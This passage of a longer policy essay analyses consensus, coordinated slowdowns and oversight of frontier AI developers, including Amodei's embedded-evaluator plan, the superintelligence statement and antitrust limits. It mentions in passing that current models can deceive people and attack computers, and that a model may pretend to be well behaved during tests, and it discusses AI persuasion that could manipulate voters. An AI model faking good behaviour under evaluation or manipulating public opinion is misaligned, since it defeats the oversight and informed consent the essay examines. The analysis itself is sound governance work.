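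He concedes that a commons could not match the largest developers' budgets, but hopes that having less money would lead it to ideas they had overlooked. A commons with a hypothetical $1 billion a year for computing would have one-fiftieth of what OpenAI expected to spend in 2026. That could pay for a great deal of safety research and independent testing, though probably not for a rival to the best closed models. With fifty times as much money it could compete, but it would then be another frontier project that might cause an accident and would have to protect its model from thieves.

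The letter's signatories recommend using efficient, specialised models, which are cheaper, for most work and saving the most capable ones for the hardest problems. A hospital might run a small model trained on medical records on its own computers, where no developer could switch it off. But the hospital could not use that one system for everything, and whoever owned the best general model would keep any political or military advantage that came with it. Asawa and Gonzalez write in *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power* that weaker open models in general avoid much of the safety problem but leave the concentration of power in place.

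Asawa and Gonzalez, both computer scientists, argue that society need not choose between unsafe AI and concentrated power, because it can spread knowledge about AI without publishing every model. Their example is nuclear weapons. Governments kept the designs secret, but enough independent scientists understood the physics to warn the public and challenge official policy. Asawa and Gonzalez think fewer and fewer people outside AI companies could do the same for AI. In their view, existing outside evaluations don't solve this problem because the companies still decide who gets access, what evaluators may examine and how much they can publish.

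One proposal is to create permanent non-profit institutions that would do frontier research, train independent experts and advise governments, with secure access to the inner workings of closed models. Its proponents note that some of today's frontier developers began with similar aims, until the cost of computing pushed them into raising money from investors. The new institutions would therefore need guaranteed support from governments, industry and philanthropists. That support would protect them from the pressure to seek investors but expose them to pressure from their funders, who could threaten to withdraw.

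Asawa and Gonzalez's argument works well for knowledge and oversight. A hundred independent experts could examine how Anthropic trains a model and publish their criticisms without making the model any easier for a criminal to use. The argument works less well for dangerous abilities. If a model could help an amateur make a pandemic virus, either everyone can run it or somebody has the power to refuse. If an independent institution controlled access, it would hold that power instead of a company. Asawa and Gonzalez don't claim to know how such an institution should work, and they want AI companies, academics, governments, funders and civil society to design it together.

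## What consensus means and when a developer can claim to lead it

Companies, governments and critics need consensus to design institutions together. People use that word loosely, for a joint statement by three companies as well as for a treaty. A more useful definition is agreement that people were free to refuse and that is broad enough to settle what happens.

### Among whom, about what and how strong

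A claim of consensus means little until someone specifies who agrees, what they agree on and how firmly. In May 2023 Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and hundreds of others signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. These three were among the people best placed to reduce that risk, but they had agreed only that doing so should be a priority, so they could keep building frontier models without breaking their word.

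Agreement among the public is broader but just as vague. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports an October poll in which 64 percent of US adults thought AI was developing too fast, 27 percent thought the pace about right and 8 percent thought it too slow. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) gave almost the same figure, 63 percent, for February. In October, about three-quarters of Democrats thought AI was developing too fast, compared with only about half of Republicans. Around 8 in 10 adults, including most people in both parties, thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control. That is close to a national consensus, but it settles little because hardly any developer would publicly disagree.

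The strength of an agreement depends on how many people share it and whether they would still share it if it meant giving something up. Polls can count supporters well but are bad at measuring how committed they are. Someone who wants AI to slow down might feel differently if that delayed a cancer drug or shrank their pension.

Consent, consultation, coordination and compliance can all look like consensus. Consent is one person's permission, such as a patient's agreement to an operation, and a thousand patients can each consent without agreeing with one another about anything. In consultation, someone asks for opinions and then decides alone. Coordination means fitting actions together for whatever reason, as drivers do by keeping to the same side of the road. Anthropic and OpenAI were at most coordinating when Anthropic paused some of its training two weeks after OpenAI did. Compliance is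 obedience to a rule, often to avoid a penalty. Defence contractors had to stop using Claude for Pentagon work whether or not they thought it was a supply chain risk. Any of these might make AI safer, but none gives a developer the authority to say it acts for everyone affected.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

The best-known attempt to make consensus a condition for building AI is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on extreme risks from technology. It calls for a ban on developing AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that such AI could be built safely and controlled, and there was "strong public buy-in". By late July 2026 the statement had 71,390 signatures, 5,000 of them from a petition by the campaign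 group Ekō.

That is fewer than one person in 100,000 worldwide, and nobody could sign against it, so the number isn't very informative. The variety of signatories is more impressive. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* calls them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. They include five Nobel laureates, religious leaders, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice.

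The Statement doesn't specify how many scientists must agree or how low they must think the risk is, and its scientific condition can't be applied without both numbers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, in which 38 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. If a later survey found that 95 percent of researchers put that chance below 10 percent, there would be broad agreement, but nearly all of them might still put the chance of catastrophe at 9 percent.

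Whether a consensus exists also depends on which scientists are counted. Many of those who know frontier models best work for the developers and own shares in them. Excluding them would waste their expertise, but counting only them would let the companies judge their own work. One solution would be to count company and independent scientists separately and require broad agreement in both groups.

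The public condition has a similar gap. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) describes a poll of 2,000 American adults in which 64 percent opposed developing superhuman AI, at least until scientists could show it was safe, and 5 percent wanted it as quickly as possible. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* divides the 64 percent into 30 percent who said "never" and 34 percent who would accept superhuman AI after confirmation that it was safe and controllable. So even if scientists gave that confirmation and convinced everyone outside the "never" group, support would reach only 70 percent. The Statement doesn't specify whether 70 percent would be "strong", or whether people outside the United States, about 96 percent of humanity, would need to be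 asked.

The institute had an interest in the result because it organised the Statement. In the same poll, 64 percent supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until it was proven safe. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on a poll published eleven months later, found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. The results may differ because of the surveys' wording or because opinion changed. Either way, a single poll is weak evidence of buy-in. Asking the same question for several years would give stronger evidence, and a legally binding vote would be stronger still.

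Dean Ball, who had joined OpenAI as head of strategic futures by the following summer, called the Statement counterproductive. Mowshowitz recounts the argument that followed in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. Ball thought any workable version would require a global body with almost unchecked power. He also asked how safety research could continue under a ban that lasted until someone had proved safety. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that reformers rightly demanded a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that child labour rules are much easier to put into practice.

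Tegmark is right that people can agree on an aim before they have a plan, but some may withdraw their support once they see the plan. Scher and colleagues' version of the ban would forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents, about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025, outside monitored facilities, and it would outlaw some AI research. Nobody knows how many of the 71,390 signatories would support that version.

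One reader of Mowshowitz's post asked whether any technology, from fire to mobile phones, had ever met both conditions. Genetic engineering came fairly close. In 1974 leading biologists called for a pause on some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and most of their colleagues observed it until a conference at Asilomar in California agreed on safety rules the next year. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, suspended the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT. It let them go ahead after a board of local residents heard both sides and recommended extra precautions. However, biologists could learn about the dangers from small experiments in secure laboratories, and the pause cost companies very little, neither of which is true of superintelligence.

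### Agreeing on an outcome or on a procedure

People can agree on what they want and still do nothing because they disagree about who should decide. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll in which 8 in 10 voters wanted a careful approach to AI but agreed little on who should regulate it. Respondents to the Future of Life Institute's poll most often chose international scientific organisations to determine the course of advanced AI, with national government agencies a very close second. They trusted AI companies considerably less.

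Agreement on a procedure lasts longer than agreement on a particular outcome. People who lose a fair election usually accept the winner, even though they wanted someone else. A procedure can also cover systems that nobody has thought of yet, whereas an agreement about one model is out of date when the next one appears.

The philosopher John Rawls asked how people with incompatible beliefs could live under the same laws. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls* explains his idea of an overlapping consensus, in which citizens support the same basic laws for different reasons. A Catholic might support religious freedom because the Church teaches that human dignity requires it, and an atheist because she wants to be left alone. Rawls contrasts this with a modus vivendi, a truce that reflects the current balance of power. In *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus* (1987), he argues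 that a settlement based only on self-interest or group interest is unstable because it depends on "a fortuitous conjunction of contingencies".

Suppose two developers agree to slow down because neither is sure of winning. If one of them then gains a six-month lead, it loses its reason to keep the agreement. The agreement would be more likely to last if each had a reason that didn't depend on who was ahead. For example, one might fear losing control of its models, and the other might have customers who cared more about reliability than speed.

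Rawls was writing about the constitution of a democracy and the state's power to coerce its citizens, so applying his ideas to AI companies is a stretch, but a defensible one. He denies that people consent to their society's basic institutions merely by staying, because most can't realistically leave. People would have even less chance of moving away from an AI that had escaped human control.

Theorists of deliberative democracy care more about how people reach agreement. In their view, a decision is legitimate if it results from an open exchange of reasons among equals, so it isn't enough to count the opinions people held before discussion. Rawls's related idea of public reason is that officials and voters deciding fundamental questions should be able to justify their choices with values and evidence that others can reasonably accept, including well-established science. A developer that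 justified a release with confidential tests would fall short of this standard, because outsiders couldn't judge the tests. But eight billion people can't hold a discussion, so someone has to choose a smaller group, perhaps by lottery, and everyone else has to trust it.

### Saunders's principles

William Saunders worked on AI alignment at OpenAI for three years before he resigned. In *Principles for the AGI Race*, he imagines himself as a physicist on the Manhattan Project and asks which rules would have let him recognize that the project had gone wrong. He prefers rules to weighing the consequences of each decision because whoever weighs them may be biased, misinformed or manipulated.

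Saunders lists eight principles, two of which apply to any decision that risks disaster. Whoever makes the decision should seek authority that is as broad and legitimate as circumstances allow, and shouldn't impose serious risks on others without overwhelming evidence of net benefit. At a minimum, some of the people involved must have no conflict of interest. Saunders thinks this rules out leaving the decision to people with a lot of money or power at stake. He also distrusts the judgement of people who have spent years building a system and making it safe, a group that would include a developer's own safety team.

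Saunders suggests that benefits 1.1 times as large as the downsides aren't enough to justify such a risk, but that ten times might be. He ranks mathematical proof as the strongest kind of evidence, but thinks it is impossible for AI. For him, the best realistic option is a safety case that the scientific community broadly accepts, backed by testing. This is close to the Statement's scientific condition. He ranks fixing one dangerous behaviour without understanding its cause far lower, because the system may have many similar faults, and ranks "vibes" last.

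Four more principles are about racing. By Saunders's definition, a developer is racing if it does something that would otherwise be bad for the world because it thinks its own victory would be better than a rival's. Such a developer should write down in advance when it would stop, keep accurate information about its rivals, compare the harm of their winning with the risks of the race, and seriously try alternatives such as negotiation. The remaining two principles are to avoid giving power to people or structures that nobody can hold accountable, and to notice when you can no longer live up to your own principles. He thinks the safest default in that case is to leave.

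Saunders left after concluding that OpenAI fell short. The first draft of its Preparedness Framework didn't rule out releasing models in the highest risk category, and a senior executive asked whether the company might sometimes want to release one. After Saunders and others objected, OpenAI promised not to release high-risk models unless it could reduce the risk. But the chief executive still decided whether a model was safe enough and could overrule the safety advisers.

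Saunders also criticises Anthropic over SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Anthropic persuaded legislators to remove a proposed state body, the Frontier Model Division, from the bill, arguing that its mandate was vague and that its politics might harm developers and start-ups. Saunders thinks a responsible company would have tried to improve the division or replace it with something better, since the division could have recruited experts to represent the public. He does credit Anthropic with some good faith for accepting that the amended bill was workable.

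The phrase "as circumstances allow" is the weak point, because a developer in a hurry can always claim that circumstances did not allow more. Saunders tries to limit this by requiring a specific, well-evidenced threat before anyone uses secrecy as an excuse. He also admits that he fears the harms of acting more than the harms of not acting. A patient with a disease that advanced AI might cure could reasonably fear inaction more.

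### Five tests for a developer

Saunders is concerned with how a developer should decide, and Rawls with how people who disagree can share rules. Neither offers a checklist for a company that wants credit for leading the world in building consensus, but their ideas can be combined into one:

1. The developer shares its evidence with people who disagree with it.
2. The people who bear the risk take part in the decision.
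3. The result binds the developer even when that is expensive.
4. Someone the developer neither picks nor pays checks that it complies.
5. Nobody counts fear of falling behind as agreement.

Sharing evidence means including unfavourable results and giving critics enough access to repeat the tests. A developer could keep instructions for making a virus from the public, but it would have to show them to some qualified people who might criticise it. It would also have to give up control over which of their conclusions became public.

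Taking part in building consensus means being able to change the result. Not everyone on earth can attend, so some people must be represented by others. A company that surveys a million people after fixing the release date has only consulted them.

A promise is binding only if something would stop the developer from breaking it when that becomes profitable. If breaking a promise to pause would earn a developer $5 billion and the penalty is $1 billion, the developer will keep the promise only if it is already willing to give up the profit. A penalty larger than the gain would bind the developer, as would a law or giving the decision to an outside body. Anthropic's original promise to pause had none of these.

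The rule about who checks compliance is strict, and many useful arrangements would fail it. An evaluator invited by a developer may find serious problems, but the developer can decline to invite them back. A public body could avoid this by charging every developer a fee and assigning the inspectors itself. The industry would still provide the money, but no company could punish an inspector by withholding it.

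Consensus needs a separate test for fear, because fear can make people go along with something none of them wants. Five developers might each prefer to slow down but keep going because the others are. An outsider might mistake this for agreement. One check is to ask each developer what it would choose if it knew that nobody could overtake it. The answer would also show whether a developer supports a slowdown only because it is behind.

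A company could do a lot of good while passing only two or three of these five tests. It needs to pass them all only if it claims to lead a consensus. Even then, leading would mean offering evidence and proposals and accepting limits before others do. Other people would have to judge whether a consensus exists.

### Four hard cases

Suppose the heads of the five largest developers agree, without consulting anyone else, not to train more capable models for a year. They might share their evidence and sign contracts with heavy penalties, but the people who bear the risk have had no part in the decision, even if most of them might be delighted with it. A pause can do harm, for example by delaying medicines, but the companies can end it at any time, whereas nobody may be able to undo the release of a superintelligence. So it would be reasonable to welcome the pause as coordination and still deny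 that five executives have the right to decide when it ends. Because they have similar incentives to restart, their agreement that it was safe to do so would also be weaker evidence than agreement among five independent people.

In another case, most of the public wants a slowdown and the companies carry on. The United States in October 2026 was close to this, although OpenAI had paused some of its training. A developer could reply that elected officials make the rules, not pollsters, and that President Trump opposed slowing down because he feared giving China an advantage. This is a serious argument, and the 64 percent of respondents who thought AI was moving too fast hadn't said how much slower it should go or what they would give up. But 67 percent of the same sample disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, and people vote for a president for many reasons besides AI. A developer that carries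 on may be acting lawfully, but it can't claim to lead a consensus.

A developer also can't treat resignation as support, because people who think they can't stop something may eventually stop complaining about it. Nearly three-quarters of Americans wanted slow and heavily regulated development, but about half expected companies to develop expert-level AI with minimal safeguards, according to the Future of Life Institute's full survey report (2025).

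A third possibility is that one reckless state permanently refuses every agreement. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, they think the next competitor would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. The reckless state therefore limits how long everyone else can safely wait, but it doesn't prevent them from agreeing. Their agreement could include an exit clause, written in advance, that applies only if an outside body verifies that the reckless state is close to catching up. Saunders insists on this kind of evidence, and wouldn't accept "maybe China could be scary" as a reason to race. If the evidence is good, fear of falling behind may justify going ahead, but it would still be without the agreement of the people exposed to the risk.

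In the last case, the developer's own AI has won the public over. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, recalls colleagues there saying, "We need to sell the public on AGI". In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the AI won over opponents 48 percent of the time. If a chatbot did the same with opponents of superintelligence, opposition would fall from 64 percent to about 33 percent. A referendum held that week might pass, even if most of the change in opinion later wore off.

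Under Rawls's account, such a vote isn't consensus if the voters were manipulated or kept uninformed. Persuasion is allowed, and an AI might change people's minds with accurate facts and good arguments. But voters may struggle to tell the difference, as the participants in those experiments did. A fairer process would let opponents use an equally good model to reach the same people, have independent checkers examine both sides' claims, and count only opinions people still held several months later. A developer confident in its arguments would lose little by agreeing to this.

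### Whether consensus gives the worst actor a veto

If nothing can happen until everyone agrees, the last party to refuse can demand payment for its agreement, or hold out indefinitely because it profits from the lack of rules. Even if each of 190 countries had an independent 95 percent chance of accepting a reasonable agreement, the chance that all of them would accept is about one in 17,000.

But consensus can fall short of unanimity. With the same odds, there is a more than 99 percent chance that at least nine-tenths of the countries accept. That figure assumes countries decide independently, when in reality many would follow the United States or China. Even so, a high threshold below 100 percent takes away most of a holdout's bargaining power. The holdout would still have its AI chips, so the others may still have to deal with what it builds.

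Who benefits from a veto also depends on what happens without agreement. If developers may build superintelligence until everyone agrees to stop, one reckless company can block the stop. Under the Statement, nobody may build it until there is agreement, so a refusal leaves the ban in place. This gives the veto to the cautious, but also to anyone with a selfish reason to prefer a permanent ban, such as a country that expects its rivals to gain more from the technology. If superintelligence would have cured diseases, that veto could lead to many deaths. A reckless company could still break the ban, but any law has this enforcement problem.

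Rawls offers another way to limit vetoes. He seeks agreement among reasonable people, meaning those who will propose fair terms and keep to them if others do. A government that rejects every possible set of terms isn't owed a veto. This principle is useful but dangerous, because the majority could call any opponent unreasonable. It would be safer to exclude parties only for refusing limits that others accept, and never for their views about AI.

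The others may then decide to use pressure. Scher and colleagues would offer reluctant countries security and access to AI infrastructure, and use economic sanctions where that failed. They think a sufficiently worried coalition led by the United States and China could suppress dangerous AI development elsewhere. This may be justified if the danger is as great as they believe, but countries that comply under pressure haven't joined a consensus. The coalition's governing council would also start with only the United States and China as members, partly because a small group can change the agreement more quickly, though nearly four-fifths of the world's people live in neither country.

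A wider membership would be fairer but would make agreement easier to block. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* finds the same trade-off in a plan to build AGI jointly. It judges its preferred version more feasible than a project led by the United Nations and less vulnerable to deadlock in the Security Council, but also less legitimate and less likely to include China.

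For an individual developer, the veto objection mostly concerns the promise to be bound even when that hurts the company, since a developer that stops alone may fall behind its competitors. The objection is a poor excuse for failing the other tests, because a holdout elsewhere can't stop a developer from showing its test results to critics or admitting an inspector it didn't choose.

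## Agreements among developers to slow down together

A company that would gladly slow down alongside its rivals may still refuse to do so alone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two AI companies, A and B, share a market worth 100. If they move at the same speed, each gets half. If only one slows down, its rival takes 80 and leaves it 20. Suppose also that a catastrophe would wipe out both companies, and that the risk of one is 10 percent if both slow down, 40 percent if only one does and 50 percent if neither does. Multiplying each company's share by the chance of avoiding a catastrophe gives the following results, with A's first and B's second:

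| | B slows down | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | 45, 45 | 12, 48 |
| A continues | 48, 12 | 25, 25 |

If developer B slows down, developer A gets 45 by slowing down too and 48 by continuing. If B continues, A gets 12 by slowing down and 25 by continuing. Whatever B does, A does better by continuing, and the same is true for B. Both therefore continue and get 25 each, although each would get 45 if both slowed down. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the term to the AI companies in July.

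The table includes only what the companies stand to lose. If B slows down, A can cut the risk to everyone else from 40 percent to 10 percent by slowing down too. A would give up only 3 points, and an executive who cared much about other people would do it. If B continues, A gives up 13 points by slowing down and cuts the risk only from 50 percent to 40 percent. So even a conscientious company has reason to find out what its rival will do.

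### Conditional promises and verification

A could promise to slow down for as long as B does. That achieves little if B can accept the offer, secretly continue and get 48. But suppose A has a probability *q* of discovering this in time to speed up again, in which case both companies get 25. B then gets an average of 48 − 23*q* by cheating. If *q* is above about 13 percent, this is less than the 45 B gets by keeping its word.

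Modest checks would be enough in this example, but a larger gain from cheating would require stronger ones. If a company that raced alone could take the whole market, undetected cheating would be worth 60, and A would need a 43 percent chance of catching it.

Checks also help companies that don't want to cheat. Suppose one racing company is as dangerous as two, so the risk is 50 percent unless both slow down. Racing alone is then worth only 40, and each company would rather slow down if the other does. But a company that slows down alone gets 10, so A should slow down only if it is more than 75 percent sure that B will too. Both companies may therefore keep racing, even though they would prefer to slow down together, because neither trusts the other enough.

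In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett turn the conditional promise into a procedure. Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause some of its research and notify the others, who would pause related work until adequate precautions were in place. Alaga and Schuett consider four ways to make developers take part: public pressure, an agreement among them, a single auditor for all of them, and a law.

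Developers cannot easily tell whether a rival has really paused. Anyone can see a new model go on sale, but a data centre training its successor looks the same from the outside as one answering users' questions, as a column in The New Indian Express, *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, points out. Verifying a pause therefore requires either someone inside the company or chips that report what they are doing. The second option needs more development. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want the US government to speed up work on verification technology for agreements between parties that distrust each other.

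### The employees' letter of July 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that AI could make the future dramatically better, but that this was not guaranteed. The leading companies thought they might be close to automating AI research, they wrote, and nobody could predict exactly how much this would speed up progress. They argued that society might therefore need "the option to buy time" to deal with new risks, improve security and strengthen oversight (quoted in Reece, 2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

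Company leaders as well as employees supported the open letter. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported 1,134 signatures at launch, and Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reported 1,224 a day later. The total later reached 1,324. The signatories included Dario Amodei, two other founders of Anthropic, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter. Sam Altman told reporters the next day that OpenAI had helped shape its wording and that he had discussed the need to slow down with White House officials.

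*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the letter's signatories asked for the ability to slow down if that ever became necessary. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and signing did not require them to change anything at work. The letter is better evidence that developers face a prisoner's dilemma, since, according to Axios, its signatories acknowledged that no company could risk slowing down alone. Employees who believe this have little reason to expect their own employer to act first.

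Fist and colleagues assessed the letter's claims and agreed that there is evidence of rapid progress towards automating AI research. They were less sure how much this would accelerate AI or how dangerous it would be, and they didn't know whether slowing down would do more good than harm. They still favoured building the tools for a slowdown now, so that a government would have them if it needed them. That is sensible given this uncertainty, provided that having the tools doesn't make a badly timed or self-interested slowdown more likely.

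### Amodei's three steps

Amodei (2026), the letter's most prominent signatory, went further six weeks later. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, he wrote that AI companies "must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities". He wanted them to take enough time to make each model safe and to let outsiders confirm that they had, but he didn't mean that they should stop training models.

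Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI. He compares studying them for that purpose to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive people and attack computers, so a slowdown would now give researchers something to study. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. Anthropic's later six-week delay is 6 to 12 percent of that time.

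His plan has three steps, which companies and governments needn't take in order:

1. Each frontier developer lets a team of outside evaluators work inside the company, with access like an employee's.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to how fast AI may advance unchecked.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify them.

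Anthropic committed itself only to the embedded evaluators. Everything else in the plan was a proposal to other people.

#### Embedded evaluators

The evaluators are supposed to check that a company follows its own safety rules, to report incidents, and to examine both how it trains its models and the finished products. This makes them the most useful part of the plan for a conditional promise, since they could tell B whether A had slowed down.

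On 15 October Anthropic announced that six people from METR, the research group that had investigated the Hugging Face attack, had company computers, office space and access to internal systems. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that customer data, legally privileged information and the design of Anthropic's models remain off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories defined in advance. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks the removal was justified, but not what it removed.

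Other evaluators get less. Anthropic has three tiers of access:

| Tier | Access | Publication | Evaluator named in October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation |
| Middle | More information | No approval, but possible redactions | None |
| Highest | Similar to an employee's | No approval, but possible redactions | METR |

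These terms are better than the ones the companies had sought. Earlier that week, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish, for fear of leaking trade secrets. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR publicly proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about what evaluators could not see.

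Anthropic says evaluators need the expertise to notice when a test fails (for example, because a model is pretending to be well behaved), financial and operational independence, enough access, and freedom to publish. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) quotes the company's comparison with bank supervision, in which government examiners work permanently inside the largest banks.

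Jacob Krell, who works at a security company, thinks the comparison with bank examiners counts against Anthropic, because large banks have whole teams of examiners who follow procedures established over decades. He expects six people to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents, according to Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He would still rather have them there than not. Six people probably can't audit everything Anthropic does, but they might well notice if it started training a new model during a pause, because that would be much harder to hide from someone with an employee's access.

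A more serious weakness is that the developers choose their evaluators. Anthropic's own proposal for a law, published in June, is stricter. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes rules under which a large developer would have to use at least one evaluator with no financial ties to it. A system for rating and assigning evaluators would stop companies from seeking out the most lenient one. Anthropic chose METR itself. To its credit, it picked a respected critic, but it could pick a more agreeable evaluator next time.

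By 30 November, Amodei said the evaluators had begun work, though Mowshowitz thought they had less access than the company had promised. OpenAI had made the same promise in September but doesn't seem to have published comparable terms by early December.

#### Coordination within and between countries

Amodei would prefer a law on the speed of AI development to an agreement among companies, because a law also covers developers that refuse to cooperate. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that, because laws take time, he wants companies to set voluntary standards in the meantime, with embedded evaluators to check them. He admits that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. No company has publicly accepted a joint limit on how fast its models improve.

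Amodei describes four possible levels of agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. One level in between is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces more capable AI. He compares this limit to SALT, the arms control talks in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cap their missile forces.

The New Indian Express's columnist objects that satellites, which could count missile silos, can't measure how fast an AI is improving itself. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 had the same limitation. It banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, which other countries could detect from a distance, but not underground tests, which they couldn't. Amodei concedes that companies might get round limits on what goes into training. Embedded evaluators would partly solve the problem among American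 companies, but it is hard to imagine Washington and Beijing letting each other's inspectors work inside their best laboratories.

The column also points out a tension in the essay, since Amodei asks the United States both to slow down and to widen its lead over China through chip controls. It cites a mathematical model of a two-player race, from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In one of the model's outcomes, the leader pauses while the laggard sprints to catch up. The laggard stops sprinting if it comes to fear a catastrophe more, but cutting off its chips doesn't increase that fear. Chip controls could still give a leader more time to pause, because a laggard with fewer chips catches up more slowly, but they don't give China a reason to agree to anything.

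### How Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Zuckerberg responded

Altman agreed with Amodei within hours and promised to admit evaluators too. International Business Times' *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* reports that he also suggested OpenAI might delay its stock market listing to focus on safety. The same article lists the companies' launches in early October, including a cheaper Claude model and a new version of ChatGPT. These launches show how little the public can tell about a slowdown from the products on sale. They don't prove bad faith, since Amodei had asked for slower gains in capability and a cheap small model isn't such a gain.

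According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", then added that research was unlikely to slow down but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Withholding capabilities while research continues is close to the opposite of Amodei's proposal. It would protect the public from misuse of new models, but the companies would keep using those models to build better ones, widening the gap between their capabilities and everyone else's.

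Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was right but the details needed work. He pointed to his July proposal for a US-backed standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. The law generally requires brokers who deal with the public to belong to FINRA, which can fine or expel them. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees it.

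Google, OpenAI and Anthropic soon began to plan such a body, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*, which relays a report by The Information from late September, lists its intended tasks. It would:

- support outside organisations that test models before release;
- write guidelines for reporting safety incidents;
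- define what the companies' voluntary commitments mean in practice;
- set qualifications for independent auditors.

The planners had not decided whether the body should also test models itself. They had wanted federal oversight, but the White House told them to find agreement within the industry first. Without the government, the body would lack mandatory membership and outside supervision, the two things that give FINRA its force. The companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, and they don't appear to have done so by early December.

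Mark Zuckerberg rejected coordination across the industry. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that Meta thinks each company should take responsibility for its own products. In terms of the table, Meta has announced in advance that it will make its own choice. It had the fourth-largest amount of computing power among the five big developers at the end of 2025, so the others could perhaps slow down a little without it, but it would catch up if they did so for long.

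### The antitrust problem

An agreement to slow down could be illegal even if every company wanted it for safety reasons. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements almost automatically, including those between competitors to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits to it.

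If OpenAI and Anthropic promised each other not to release a better model before March, they would limit what customers can buy and spare themselves the cost of competing. US antitrust law allows up to ten years in prison for serious violations, and customers or rivals can sue for three times their losses.

Good intentions are a weak defence in an antitrust case. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association had banned competitive bidding, arguing that low bids would lead to shoddy and dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this argument, reasoning that Congress had chosen competition and that an industry couldn't defend an agreement by claiming that competition itself was harmful. Developers who defended a joint slowdown by saying that racing makes AI dangerous would be making much the same argument.

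The government also has reason to be suspicious of companies that jointly slow a technology down. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to delay devices that reduce air pollution. The companies settled without admitting to a conspiracy. The delay benefited the carmakers and left the public breathing dirtier air. A court would have to decide whether an AI slowdown was different, probably using evidence supplied by the AI developers.

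Courts are usually more lenient about joint safety standards. A shared test of models' hacking ability doesn't limit how many models a company may sell or when, and it can help customers compare products. But companies can also use a standard to shut out a rival. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit packed a standards meeting with new members to vote down a rival product made of plastic, and the Supreme Court held that they could be liable. Congress has since reduced the damages a standards body faces if it notifies the government of its work and follows open and balanced procedures, but this protection doesn't cover the companies that take part.

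Hassabis's body could therefore defend writing tests more easily than setting release dates. The distinction is not always clear, because a rule that nobody may release a model until it passes a very hard test also delays releases. Such a rule would be easier to defend if outsiders helped write it, any developer could take part, and each company decided for itself whether to follow it.

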